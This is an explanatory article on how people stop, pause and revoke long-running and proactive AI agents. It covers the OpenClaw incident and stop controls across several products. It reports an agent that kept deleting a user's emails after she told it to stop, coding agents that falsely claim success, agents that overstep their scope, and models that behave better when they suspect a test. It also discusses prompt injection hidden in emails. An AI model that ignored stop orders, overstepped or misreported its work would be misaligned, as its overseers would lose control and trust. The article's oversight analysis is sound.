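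Yue's screenshot shows that she messaged the agent at 6:00 pm to ask what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports over 200. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, says "hundreds". The headline of the entry in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate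 Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox". That seems unlikely, because a comment in one of the agent's commands describes moving emails to the trash except for recent ones and those on a list to keep. Gmail normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed. Compaction explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why her three messages failed to stop it.

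In the version Yue was using, the harness probably treated her messages as ordinary text. According to its release notes, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of phrases that make the harness abort a run in a beta version numbered for 24 February, with additions including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The third phrase Yue had typed, "stop don't do anything", appears in the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the match is so close that coincidence seems unlikely.

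The harness may have held her messages until the run ended, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. The session log could settle this by showing whether the messages reached the model before its next command. A shorter phrase might also have worked, since the developers described the change as an expansion of an existing list.

### Asking the model to stop

An ordinary message stops an agent only if the model reads and follows it. The harness has to hold the message until it next calls the model, which may be after a long command finishes. The model then interprets the message in context, and could misread "Do not do that" if it has started several things since the user last wrote. Even a short delay can do harm. An agent that deletes 20 emails every ten seconds will delete another 120 in a minute.

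In an enforced stop, the harness recognises the command and makes no further calls for that run, so the stop works even if the model has lost its instructions or would otherwise have continued.

OpenClaw now accepts both enforced stops and requests to the model in the same chat box. A message that consists only of a listed phrase, such as "stop", "abort" or "please stop", triggers an enforced stop. By default, the harness passes other messages to the model to guide the run. "Please stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so it would only be a request. Exact matching keeps the harness from aborting on messages such as "Don't stop until the tests pass". Cautious users can change a setting so that any message sent during a run aborts it and starts a new one.

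An enforced stop can also fail because the sender isn't authorized. OpenClaw drops a /stop command from anyone its settings don't list as an allowed sender, so All Things How, a how-to site, advises users whose command has no effect to check that they are listed. Starting a long, harmless job and trying to stop it from the phone is a good test to run before giving an agent access to anything valuable.

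A stop button doesn't necessarily stop the agent. When a user clicks stop on an agent in Slack, Slack halts any message the agent is posting and sends an event to the developer's app. The app must then stop the work, clean up and notify Slack that the session is no longer processing. If the developer never subscribed to that event, or handled it badly, the text would stop appearing while the agent kept working.

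### Interrupting Claude Code

Claude Code treats a typed "stop" as an ordinary message. According to Anthropic, if the user sends it while Claude is running a tool, Claude Code delivers it after the tool finishes. Pressing Ctrl+Enter delivers it sooner, but if a shell command is running, Claude Code usually moves the command to the background, where it continues. A user trying to halt a script that is deleting files could therefore get the message to Claude without stopping the script.

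Pressing Esc interrupts the turn directly, and Claude Code then sends any queued messages. If the shop owner had queued "Then do the garden furniture", pressing Esc would end the work on the lamps and start the furniture. To stop both, she would have to press Esc again, or take back the queued message with the up arrow before pressing Esc the first time.

Background sessions are easier to leave running by mistake because they don't need an open terminal. A user can attach to one to watch it, but Anthropic says that detaching never stops the session. This is true even if the user detaches by pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt, which ends many other command-line programs. A /loop that is waiting for its next run still starts on schedule after the user has left. If the loop sets its own intervals, Anthropic tells users to press Esc before detaching to cancel the next wake-up. Typing /stop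 ends the whole session.

Users can also reply to a background session from a list of all their sessions without opening it. There, a reply of exactly "/stop" ends the session immediately, but "stop" without the slash joins the queue of messages for the model. If the list entry is a shell command rather than an agent, "/stop" goes to that command as typed input.

Closing a laptop pauses background sessions until the computer wakes, but shutting it down stops them. Willison noted in February 2026 that quitting the desktop app only postponed a scheduled task in Claude Cowork, because the task ran when the user reopened the app.

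### Helper agents and background commands

Stopping the main agent achieves little if its helpers carry on. The numbers can be large. In OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, the default settings allow each session five active helpers, and helpers can start helpers of their own down to a fifth level. In principle, one agent could have

5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ + 5⁵ = 3,905

active descendants.

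In OpenClaw, typing /stop in the main agent's chat cancels the main agent and all its helpers, and clears the queue. Programs that control OpenClaw can use narrower commands. An ordinary abort request that doesn't name a particular run stops only the main agent, so a "Stop" button connected to that request would leave the helpers running.

When a user asks OpenClaw to stop, it reports how many helpers it stopped and how many it failed to stop. It also warns that acknowledging the request doesn't mean every process has ended. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running. OpenClaw instructs users to end these by asking the agent to kill them, which means relying on the model again, possibly the same one that caused the problem.

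OpenClaw can resume helpers interrupted by a restart, once it has confirmed that the person who started them still has permission. Helpers that the user explicitly stopped stay stopped, so someone who runs to the computer, as Yue did, should stop the work before restarting anything. All Things How also distinguishes the /stop command, which ends one session, from `openclaw gateway stop`, which shuts down the program that all the sessions share.

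On Cloudflare's platform, a developer can force a helper agent to stop, which also stops any helpers it has started. But Cloudflare keeps the helper's stored data and restarts the helper the next time another agent calls it. If the main agent is still running, it could restart the helper a moment later, so the developer needs to stop the main agent first.

According to Anthropic, the /tasks command in Claude Code lists everything running in the background of the current session and lets the user stop each item. The list is worth checking because background commands in a local session have no time limit. When an ordinary command reaches its timeout, Claude Code usually moves it to the background instead of ending it. Exiting Claude Code ends these commands, but they keep running if the user moves the session to the background. In cloud sessions and other unattended runs, Claude Code stops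 background commands at a time limit.

A stopped command can also run again. If a user moves a session to the background while Claude is running a shell command, Claude Code usually waits about ten seconds and then stops the command. The background session has no record that the command started, so Claude may run it a second time. This might be harmless for a script that uploads prices, but a script that charges customers could charge some of them twice.

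### Pausing and cancelling schedules

Ending a run doesn't cancel the next scheduled one, because the timer that starts each run is separate from the run itself. The shop owner could stop her agent and every helper at 3 pm and still find the agent changing prices at 6 pm.

Users can pause Claude Code's cloud tasks with a switch. Anthropic keeps a paused task's configuration but starts no new runs until the user turns the task back on. Deleting the task also removes its configuration. Anthropic describes the switch only as controlling future runs, and each run has its own session, so the user may need to open a run already under way to stop it.

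The run history can mislead someone checking whether a stop worked. Claude Code labels a run "Cancelled" when the user archives its session, even if the run had already succeeded.

If a team deletes the access token that lets a monitoring tool start a cloud task, the tool can no longer start it, but the nightly schedule and any GitHub trigger still can. Deleting the token is the right response when an outsider has obtained it. Pausing the whole task is safer when the task is behaving badly.

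The user can stop a /loop task, or any other task scheduled inside a session, by asking Claude to cancel it, which Claude does with a tool. Setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` turns off the session scheduler without relying on the model, so existing tasks stop firing and /loop becomes unavailable. Cloud tasks continue because they don't use that scheduler. /loop tasks also expire after seven days, but that is far too long to wait if a loop is causing harm.

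Events may remain in an agent's inbox while it is paused, and new ones can accumulate there. When the shop owner turns her agent back on, it may immediately process the supplier's price list with the same faulty instructions. She should correct the instructions and review the waiting events before resuming the agent.

### Revoking access

Revoking access helps when the owner can't find the process or isn't sure it has stopped. If she disconnects the agent from the marketplace, the marketplace should refuse any further price change made with the same credentials, whether it comes from the main agent, a helper or a forgotten script. The model may still run and use tokens, however, and it may try another way to finish the job, so she should check what else it can reach.

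Background agents often use a person's credentials. Claude Code's cloud tasks act under the user's GitHub identity and linked accounts, and new tasks include all of the user's connectors by default. The user can remove one connector from a task or several at once, but the task can still use any that remain. Disconnecting an account may also break other tasks that use it.

Disconnecting an account may also stop a task only temporarily. Suppose a developer disconnects GitHub on Monday to stop a faulty cloud task, then reconnects it on Tuesday to work on something else. The task is still within its 72-hour grace period, so it resumes automatically. Pausing the task first would have prevented this.

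If the owner changes the shared password or token after an interruption, OpenClaw does not resume helpers that were working under the old one. It keeps their results so the owner can inspect them and start new work if appropriate.

### Switching the feature off for an organisation

Cloud tasks belong to individual accounts, so a manager may not know which employee's task is causing a problem. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can turn off scheduled tasks for every member with one setting. Existing tasks stop running, and members can't create new ones. An Enterprise organisation that uses custom roles can also limit which members can use scheduled tasks.

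The setting quickly contains a task that nobody can identify, but it also stops everyone's useful tasks. It covers schedules in Anthropic's cloud but not /loop, which runs on employees' own machines and has to be disabled with the environment variable. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the setting also ends runs already in progress, so an owner who uses it in an emergency should check those separately.

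After a paused subscription becomes active again, users must turn their tasks back on themselves. Anthropic describes no such step for when an owner turns the feature back on, so a faulty task might restart immediately unless its creator has paused or deleted it.

| Control | What it stops | What may continue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esc in Claude Code | The current turn, or the next wake-up of a self-paced loop | Queued messages, background commands | Anthropic; Anthropic |
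| Detaching from a background session | Nothing | The session and its loops | Anthropic |
| /stop in an OpenClaw chat | The session's work, its queue and its helpers | Commands deliberately started in the background | OpenClaw |
| Stop button in Slack | The message the agent is posting | The agent's work, until the developer's app stops it | Slack |
| Forced stop of a Cloudflare helper | The helper and any helpers it started | Stored data, and the helper itself after another call | Cloudflare |
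| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` | /loop and other session schedules | Cloud tasks | Anthropic |
| Deleting a cloud task's access token | Runs started by web request | Runs started by a schedule or GitHub | Anthropic |
| Owner's setting for cloud tasks | All members' cloud tasks | Schedules on members' own computers | Anthropic |

### Actions already sent

Even a stop that works perfectly prevents only the agent's later actions. *Panic Stop*, part of the documentation for a small agent project called GoClaw, states that the stop can't recall a network request already sent or undo a finished command. GoClaw also recognises its stop phrases only in message channels such as Telegram, not in web requests or scheduled jobs.

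If the shop owner stops the agent just as it sends price 401, the marketplace may still apply the change. The agent's log may not show whether it did, just as after a crash, so she has to check the marketplace.

She should therefore start with an enforced stop, which is quick and prevents most of the new damage. Revoking marketplace access is a sensible next step, since it also blocks the upload script if the stop missed it. She then has until 6 pm to pause the schedule. She should start restoring the 400 prices only after that, because a helper or script that was still running could overwrite her corrections.

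Like a budget cutoff, an abrupt stop can leave work half done. For example, a shop's lamps might be priced in euros while its chairs are still in pounds. For most jobs, this is still better than letting a faulty agent continue. The harness could reduce the problem by finishing or reversing the current small step before stopping the agent, if this takes only seconds and doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

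### The EU's stop requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. A button that stopped the model instantly but left half of a shop's prices in the wrong currency might not meet that standard.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. For systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

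How far the rule will apply to general assistants is uncertain, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. An assistant that sorts email and books travel isn't high-risk merely because it acts alone. If an employer used the same assistant to rank job applicants, that use would probably be high-risk, and the employer could take on the provider's duties by changing the system's purpose. Whether the rule applies is harder to predict when a vendor advertises an assistant for almost any office task without mentioning recruitment. The Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks within the high-risk areas it lists, unless the system profiles people.

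Tidying a personal inbox isn't one of the listed uses, so the requirement probably wouldn't have covered Yue's agent even if it had been in force.

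## Always-on assistants that choose their own tasks

A person can stop an agent only if they know it is working, and an always-on assistant may be working on something nobody asked for. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes an example from the launch of dots in September 2026. A tester's dot noticed that he or she had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared an invoice and sent it once the tester approved.

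OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as agents that take on "ongoing responsibility" for goals that the user sets. When a dot finishes one task, such as sending an invoice, it looks for the next thing to do.

### How an assistant finds work

A timer or an event such as a new email may wake the assistant. OpenClaw's developers call the timer a heartbeat. Once awake, the assistant reads the sources it can access and decides whether anything in them deserves attention. It then acts, asks its owner, or goes back to sleep.

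In the invoice example, the dot first had to find out that the article had been published, perhaps from an editor's email, then search for an invoice and find none. It also had to judge that the missing invoice was a mistake, since the tester might have written the article for free. A scheduled task could have done most of this, but someone would first have had to think of setting it up, for instance to check every Friday for unbilled articles.

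The judgement is difficult partly because so little of what an assistant reads matters. Suppose it reads 200 messages and calendar entries a day, and two of them deserve attention. It catches 90% of the important ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On an average day it raises

2 × 0.9 + 198 × 0.02 = 5.76 items,

and more than two thirds of them are useless. The vendor could make the assistant stricter, but then it would probably miss more of what matters. Owners notice useless alerts and complain about them, whereas they may never learn what the assistant missed. A vendor that relied on complaints would therefore tend to make its assistant too quiet.

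International Business Times Australia reports that Anthropic's Claude Duet is supposed to raise only what it determines needs a person's attention, and that Anthropic concedes the assistant can misjudge urgency or misread context. In October 2026, the company was still adjusting how often Duet checked accounts and contacted users.

OpenAI had tried a more limited version a year earlier. Its Pulse feature, launched in September 2025, did most of its research at night, according to VentureBeat. It drew on the user's past chats, memory and feedback, and delivered a summary the next day. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*, reports that OpenAI withdrew Pulse in June 2026 and told users who wanted something similar to set up a scheduled daily briefing. About three months later, Dots brought back unprompted research and combined it with an agent that can act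 on the findings.

### What four assistants may begin unasked

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, a dot with no assigned task does "proactive research" in the apps its user has connected. A dot can also respond to events, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) gives the example of one that investigates a bug as soon as someone mentions it in Slack.

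OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, lists what the company hopes dots will find. A dot might notice an unexpected increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might see that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the owner approves. At work, it might find a sales lead overnight and help tailor the pitch.

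At launch, ChatGPT labelled a dot's activity as in progress, scheduled or completed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. Users could also open the dot's cloud computer to see what it was doing. In December, OpenAI added a fuller view, which users open by tapping the dot's profile. It shows the dot's work in progress across ChatGPT, Slack and text messages, its recent results and whatever it is watching in the background. Users can delete tasks there, and Ortiz (2026) writes in *Dots opens up* that they can also stop or redirect them. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what makes a task count as completed.

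Claude Duet also starts work without a prompt. It monitors connected apps, sends a briefing each morning and flags items during the day. Anthropic's examples are mostly small-business chores, such as checking Stripe or QuickBooks for unpaid invoices and preparing payroll for review. One tab lists ongoing tasks, and finished work such as a slide deck appears in a separate section. The user decides when a task is complete.

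Published accounts of Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark are less clear about what either may start on its own. Dimache lists Muse among the agents that can start without a prompt, but the uses Shivam describes, such as filling in forms and booking appointments, seem like errands a user has assigned. Meta has been testing a service in which a human contractor takes over some phone calls that Muse couldn't complete.

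Shivam reports that Gemini Spark can take information from Gmail, organise it in a spreadsheet, and maintain documents or calendars "based on ongoing instructions". The user has at least named the document, so Spark has less to decide for itself than a dot that looks for anything useful.

| Assistant | What it may begin unasked | How it shows its work | Who closes a task | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
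| Dots | Reading connected sources and saving private notes | A view of current work, watched items and recent results | The user can delete a task, but OpenAI gives no rule for completion | Search Engine Journal, September 2026; OpenAI, December 2026 |
| Claude Duet | Monitoring connected apps, flagging items and writing a morning briefing | A tab for ongoing tasks and a section for finished work | Only the user can mark it complete | International Business Times Australia, October 2026 |
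| Muse | No examples given | No task view described | No rule given | Shivam, October 2026 |
| Gemini Spark | Upkeep of documents and calendars under ongoing instructions | No task view described | No rule given | Shivam, October 2026 |

### Read-only research in dots

OpenAI's main safeguard limits what a dot can do when it starts work that its user didn't request. During this proactive research, the dot can read sources its user has permitted and save private notes. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Search Engine Journal, the research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Neither the dot nor the user's Custom Rules can lift these limits.

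A mistake therefore does little damage at first. If the dot wrongly concludes that a client hasn't paid, the result is an incorrect note and some used computing time, whereas an assistant that could act during its research might already have sent the client a reminder. The limit on acting during research also holds if the model loses its instructions.

The word "directly" matters, though, because a dot can act on what it finds, under the usual rules and safety checks. Digital Trends explains that Custom Rules can let a dot take a kind of action without approval, require approval for it, or block it. The read-only limit covers only the research, so if a user has let the dot send invoices without approval, the limit wouldn't necessarily stop it from billing someone based on its own research.

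A mistake made during research can also persist in the dot's private notes. The read-only tools keep the dot from immediately acting on an instruction hidden in a stranger's email. But the dot could save a misleading note from that email, and the note could affect a later task in which the dot can act. Cursor describes the same risk for its automations.

OpenAI has tested how well the model resists these attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model that powered dots at launch, Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts in an automated test of instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. This is a large improvement, but an always-on assistant may face attacks for years. If it met one attack of that quality every day, and each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be

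1 − 0.9979³⁶⁵ ≈ 54%.

Most people would face far fewer skilled attacks than that, and dots have safety checks beyond the model. The calculation still suggests why OpenAI would want to restrict the tools as well as train the model.

### User-marked completion in Claude Duet

Under Anthropic's rule, Duet can report that it has finished a task, but only the user can mark it complete. If the task is a cash-flow forecast, the user can check the figures in the spreadsheet before taking the task off the list.

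The rule guards against false claims of success, which Zeng and colleagues found to be common among coding agents. It also suits work with no test to run. A program can check whether a forecast adds up, but the user is more likely to know that a big customer is about to leave.

Closing finished tasks takes the user some effort, however. If Duet finished ten tasks a day and its user closed six, 120 finished tasks would still be open after 30 days. The user would have trouble finding the few that needed a decision. A busy person might clear them all at once without reading them, much as people approve permission prompts out of habit.

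An open task could also use resources. International Business Times Australia doesn't report whether Duet keeps working on a task that it considers finished but the user hasn't closed. If Duet just waits, the rule's only drawback is clutter. If it keeps checking for changes, each task the user forgets to close gives it ongoing permission to do a little work. Closing every task would still leave Duet's general monitoring running, so the rule gives the user the final say over each job but not a way to end the service.

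A product could adopt both safeguards, since one limits what the assistant does before anyone has agreed to a task and the other specifies who accepts the result. The read-only limit seems more important for an assistant that chooses its own work, because an email sent on a wrong guess can't be recalled, whereas an unread list is only an annoyance.

### Codex's Persistent mode

In August 2026, reporters found signs that OpenAI was considering a coding agent that would keep working until the user put it to sleep. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* credits Wired with first noticing the feature, called "Persistent mode", in the public code for the command-line version of Codex. Other code appeared to describe a feature called "Proactivity", with which the agent would create follow-up tasks for itself.

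A Codex goal stays active only until the model marks it complete or something else stops it. But under Persistent mode with Proactivity, completing the original request could lead to more work. After fixing a bug, the agent might decide to add tests, then tidy the code they cover, then update the documentation.

Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many follow-ups each task produces. If every finished task leads to r new ones on average, and r is less than 1, the expected total is

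1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

If each task leads to an average of r follow-up tasks, one request produces an expected total of two tasks when r = 0.5, ten when r = 0.9, and fifty when r = 0.98, counting the original. Once r reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. A small change in how readily the model suggests follow-ups could therefore greatly change the user's bill, and the user has no easy way to see the rate in advance.

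The code included a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much computing power the model uses on a task. Gizmodo suggests it was probably meant to avoid using too many tokens overnight. The setting would slow token use, but only a budget or a limit on chain length would cap the total.

OpenAI didn't answer Gizmodo's questions before publication, and code in a public repository doesn't commit a company to releasing anything. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since released or dropped the mode. In its December announcement about dots, OpenAI doesn't mention the mode but says that a dot can start and manage tasks in Codex. Some of what the code described may therefore have reached customers through dots, although a dot's unprompted research is read-only.

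Gizmodo adds that Codex users had been complaining about the opposite problem, that the agent stopped before finishing its task. Persistent mode would address that complaint, but so would a better check of whether the task is finished, and that wouldn't leave the agent looking for more to do afterwards.

### The case for help nobody asked for

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, made the vendors' case when Pulse launched. VentureBeat quotes her as saying that the best human assistants understand a person's goals and help without waiting for a prompt, but that only wealthy people have had access to them. She added that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo writes that chatbot users have to give specific instructions and understand what the AI can do.

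This argument works well for problems that people overlook. Someone who hasn't noticed that their internet bill went up won't ask for help with it. The argument is weaker for problems a person could have listed in advance. The instruction "Tell me when a regular bill rises" covers the same case, and a user who writes it knows what the assistant is reading and why. Letting an assistant choose its own tasks is worth the extra risks only if it finds many valuable things that people wouldn't think to ask for.

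There is little public evidence on this. Ortiz, who describes herself as one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, writes that her dot began sending observations that "honestly amazed" her without any input beyond setup. She doesn't say what the observations were or how many notices were useless. This is one person's experience, though it carries some weight because she had expected to be unimpressed.

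Interest in these assistants is easier to measure than their usefulness. The Indian Express cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. The estimate doesn't measure how many people kept the app or let it act for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the company had started dots with a small group partly to learn how people use them. When OpenAI widened access in December, its announcement described examples and improvements but included no figures on use.

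The most useful figures would be the share of unprompted suggestions that people accept and how that share changes after a few months. A trial could go further by giving all participants the same assistant and turning on unprompted research for a random half. Researchers could then compare how many bills and deadlines each group missed, and weigh any benefit against the time people spent reading notices. Platformer raised this issue when Pulse came out, asking how often people want a language model to contact them unprompted.

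### Scope, privacy and unwelcome visitors

A reviewer can compare an agent's actions with a specific instruction such as "fix this bug", but almost any action could seem to be within the scope of "look after my inbox". Qu and colleagues found that coding agents overstepped less often when the user had stated what was authorised, and an open mandate leaves most of that unstated. Custom Rules fill part of this gap, but they cover only the situations the user thought of.

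OpenAI's decision to hold back a newer model shows that keeping a model within its scope is still difficult. The day before dots launched, an OpenAI safety executive said the company was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen slightly short of its standard for keeping to authorised work. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports the statement and Altman's reply that the model was only "a little bit worse" on a few evaluations. Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

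OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging but limited evidence about dots. Programming inside OpenAI is very different from looking after someone's bills, and models may behave better when they suspect a test. In a closely related set of simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work. OpenAI had also expanded the range of models behind dots by December, so results for Astra may not apply to every dot.

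Looking for unrequested work also requires more reading than carrying out a request. An assistant can prepare an invoice from the details of one job, but to discover that an invoice is missing, it may have to read the correspondence with every client. The clients haven't agreed to this and probably don't know about it. With dots, OpenAI has added a Privacy Center where users can see what their dot may access and how OpenAI uses their information. This helps users but gives no say to the people they correspond with.

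Some companies don't want these assistants on their websites. Shivam reports that Amazon blocked Muse as an unauthorised agent and objected to how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta disputed the security concerns and said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. International Business Times Australia says that Yelp and Delta Air Lines have also reportedly moved to block several companies' agents.

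If a shop blocks an assistant that is watching a price, a poorly designed product might not notify the user. The user could then assume that nothing had changed, as with a paused ChatGPT task.

### What takes the place of an end point

One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that watches for apartments within the user's budget. The dot has no test that ends the search once the user has somewhere to live, so if the user signs a lease without telling it, something else has to end the search.

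The dot might find the lease in the user's email and work out that the search is over. That would be the most convenient outcome, but it depends on the model's judgement and on the right inbox being connected, and it can't happen if the user signed on paper.

Narrow permissions make the search less harmful, but they don't end it. A dot that can only read listings can't book a viewing or pay a deposit for someone who no longer needs a home. Narrow permissions also make the search easier to forget, since its owner has little reason to remember it if it does no harm.

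Sleeping between checks keeps the cost down. If the dot checks once a day for two minutes, it is idle more than 99.8% of the time. But sleep ends only that day's run, and the next timer starts another. Anthropic describes this cycle as repeating indefinitely.

Since December, users have been able to open the dot's profile, see the apartment watch and delete it, which ends the search properly. This is probably the best of the available substitutes for users who check every week, because they know whether the task still matters, but it doesn't help those who never open the page. A monthly message asking "Do you still want this?" would reach more people, and a lack of reply could count as a no. OpenAI didn't describe such a message in its announcement.

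An expiry date stops a task even if the user has forgotten about it. ChatGPT's ordinary scheduled tasks can have end conditions and may pause when inactive, and Tarre reports that a task also pauses if the user deletes the chat it belongs to. OpenAI's December announcement mentions no comparable rule for the things a dot has chosen to watch. However, a dot that stopped checking for bill increases after 90 days could miss one on day 91. A reasonable compromise for tasks that only read might be to renew them automatically unless the user leaves several notices in a row unopened.

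In some cases, the only limit left is the user's allowance. Duet's background monitoring counts towards the plan's limits, so a user who gives it a lot to watch has less for everything else. It is less clear what counts for dots. TechRadar wrote at launch that only work towards a set goal would count, whereas Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you*, from 13 October, reports that work a dot does on its own counts too, after a first month of extended limits. In December, OpenAI was still offering "temporarily extended usage". An allowance that renews each month only interrupts a forgotten search. It may also cut off something the user needs, because it applies to the apartment watch and a payroll reminder alike.

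Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI says dots are now on by default in Enterprise workspaces and free until 13 January 2027, with billing from the next day. (Ortiz says the default setting starts when the trial ends.) The service continues after the trial unless an administrator steps in, so the trial doesn't test whether anyone still wants it, as one that required renewal would. Before 14 January, a company should therefore find out which employees have dots and what each dot is watching.

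Individual users can set an end point themselves. "Look for apartments until 1 June, or until I tell you I have signed a lease" adds only one line to the open instruction. A scheduled task with an end date would be safer than relying on the dot to remember that instruction, and the user could renew it if the search took longer.

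## Runs of a day or more: what they produced and what ended them

An assistant that watches for apartments may keep the task for months, but it is idle for nearly all of that time. In some coding projects, agents have worked almost continuously for a day, a week or longer. The published accounts describe in detail what the agents produced, and some explain why the work stopped.

OpenAI used a single Codex agent to build a design tool in about 25 hours. The agent started from an empty project with full access to its environment, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. OpenAI describes the result as real and testable, but "not perfect or production-ready". Cursor's *Share your experience with Long-running Agents*, a forum thread for customer feedback, lists three jobs that early testers ran: a chat platform (36 hours), a mobile app based on an existing web app (30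 hours) and a reworked login and permissions system (25 hours).

Other projects ran many agents at once. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents spent two weeks writing a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a processor can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, moved to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Wilson Lin of Cursor told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, how he used about 2,000 agents to build a web browser called FastRender.

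| Run | Elapsed time | Agents at once | Tokens or cost | Human involvement | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex design tool | About 25 hours | 1 | About 13 million tokens | Wrote the specification, then let Codex run | OpenAI, undated |
| Jobs by Cursor's early testers | 25, 30 and 36 hours | Not given | Not given | Approved a plan first | Cursor, undated |
| FastRender browser | About a week | About 2,000 at peak | Trillions of tokens | None during the run | Willison, January 2026; Willison, January 2026 |
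| C compiler | Two weeks | 16 | Just under $20,000 | Kept improving the tests | Carlini, February 2026 |
| Bun port | 11 days | About 64 at peak | About $165,000 | Checked the work on most days and changed the instructions | Sumner, July 2026 |

### The C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran each agent in a Ralph loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. He prompted Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. The script had no test for perfection, so the loop could not finish on its own. It ended once by accident, when an agent ran a command that killed it.

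Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. No agent coordinated the rest, and each usually took the next obvious problem.

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because every agent could take a different test. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. He kept their output to a few lines and put the details in a log file to keep them from filling the context window. Claude also can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples. Sixteen independent samples of 10% would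 cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so the fast option couldn't fully replace the suite.

The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Because this was one enormous task, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the test recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow down where the fault was. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files, though they still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

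The finished compiler ran to about 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, along with large programs such as the database SQLite, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, it relied on GCC to compile the code for an early stage of starting Linux, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its output was also less efficient than GCC's, even with all its optimisations turned on and all of GCC's turned off.

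Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and bug fixes often broke things that already worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. He had run the agents for two weeks when he published, and he planned to let them continue afterwards.

Carlini released the source code, and Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, examined it. Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook implementation, according to Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*.

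### The Bun port

Bun had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves. Failing to free memory, or freeing it twice, had repeatedly caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before a program runs. Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun into Rust by hand.

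Before starting 64 agents, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and saved the conclusions as a guide. Agents then wrote a second guide to how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He read both guides and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Four agents handled each piece of work. One wrote the code, two looked for reasons it might be wrong, and the last applied their corrections. The reviewers used separate context windows that didn't include the first agent's reasoning.

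Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with each other. One agent used a Git command to set aside uncommitted changes, another restored some, and a third command discarded work. The computer didn't have enough disk space to give each agent its own copy of the project, so Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies.

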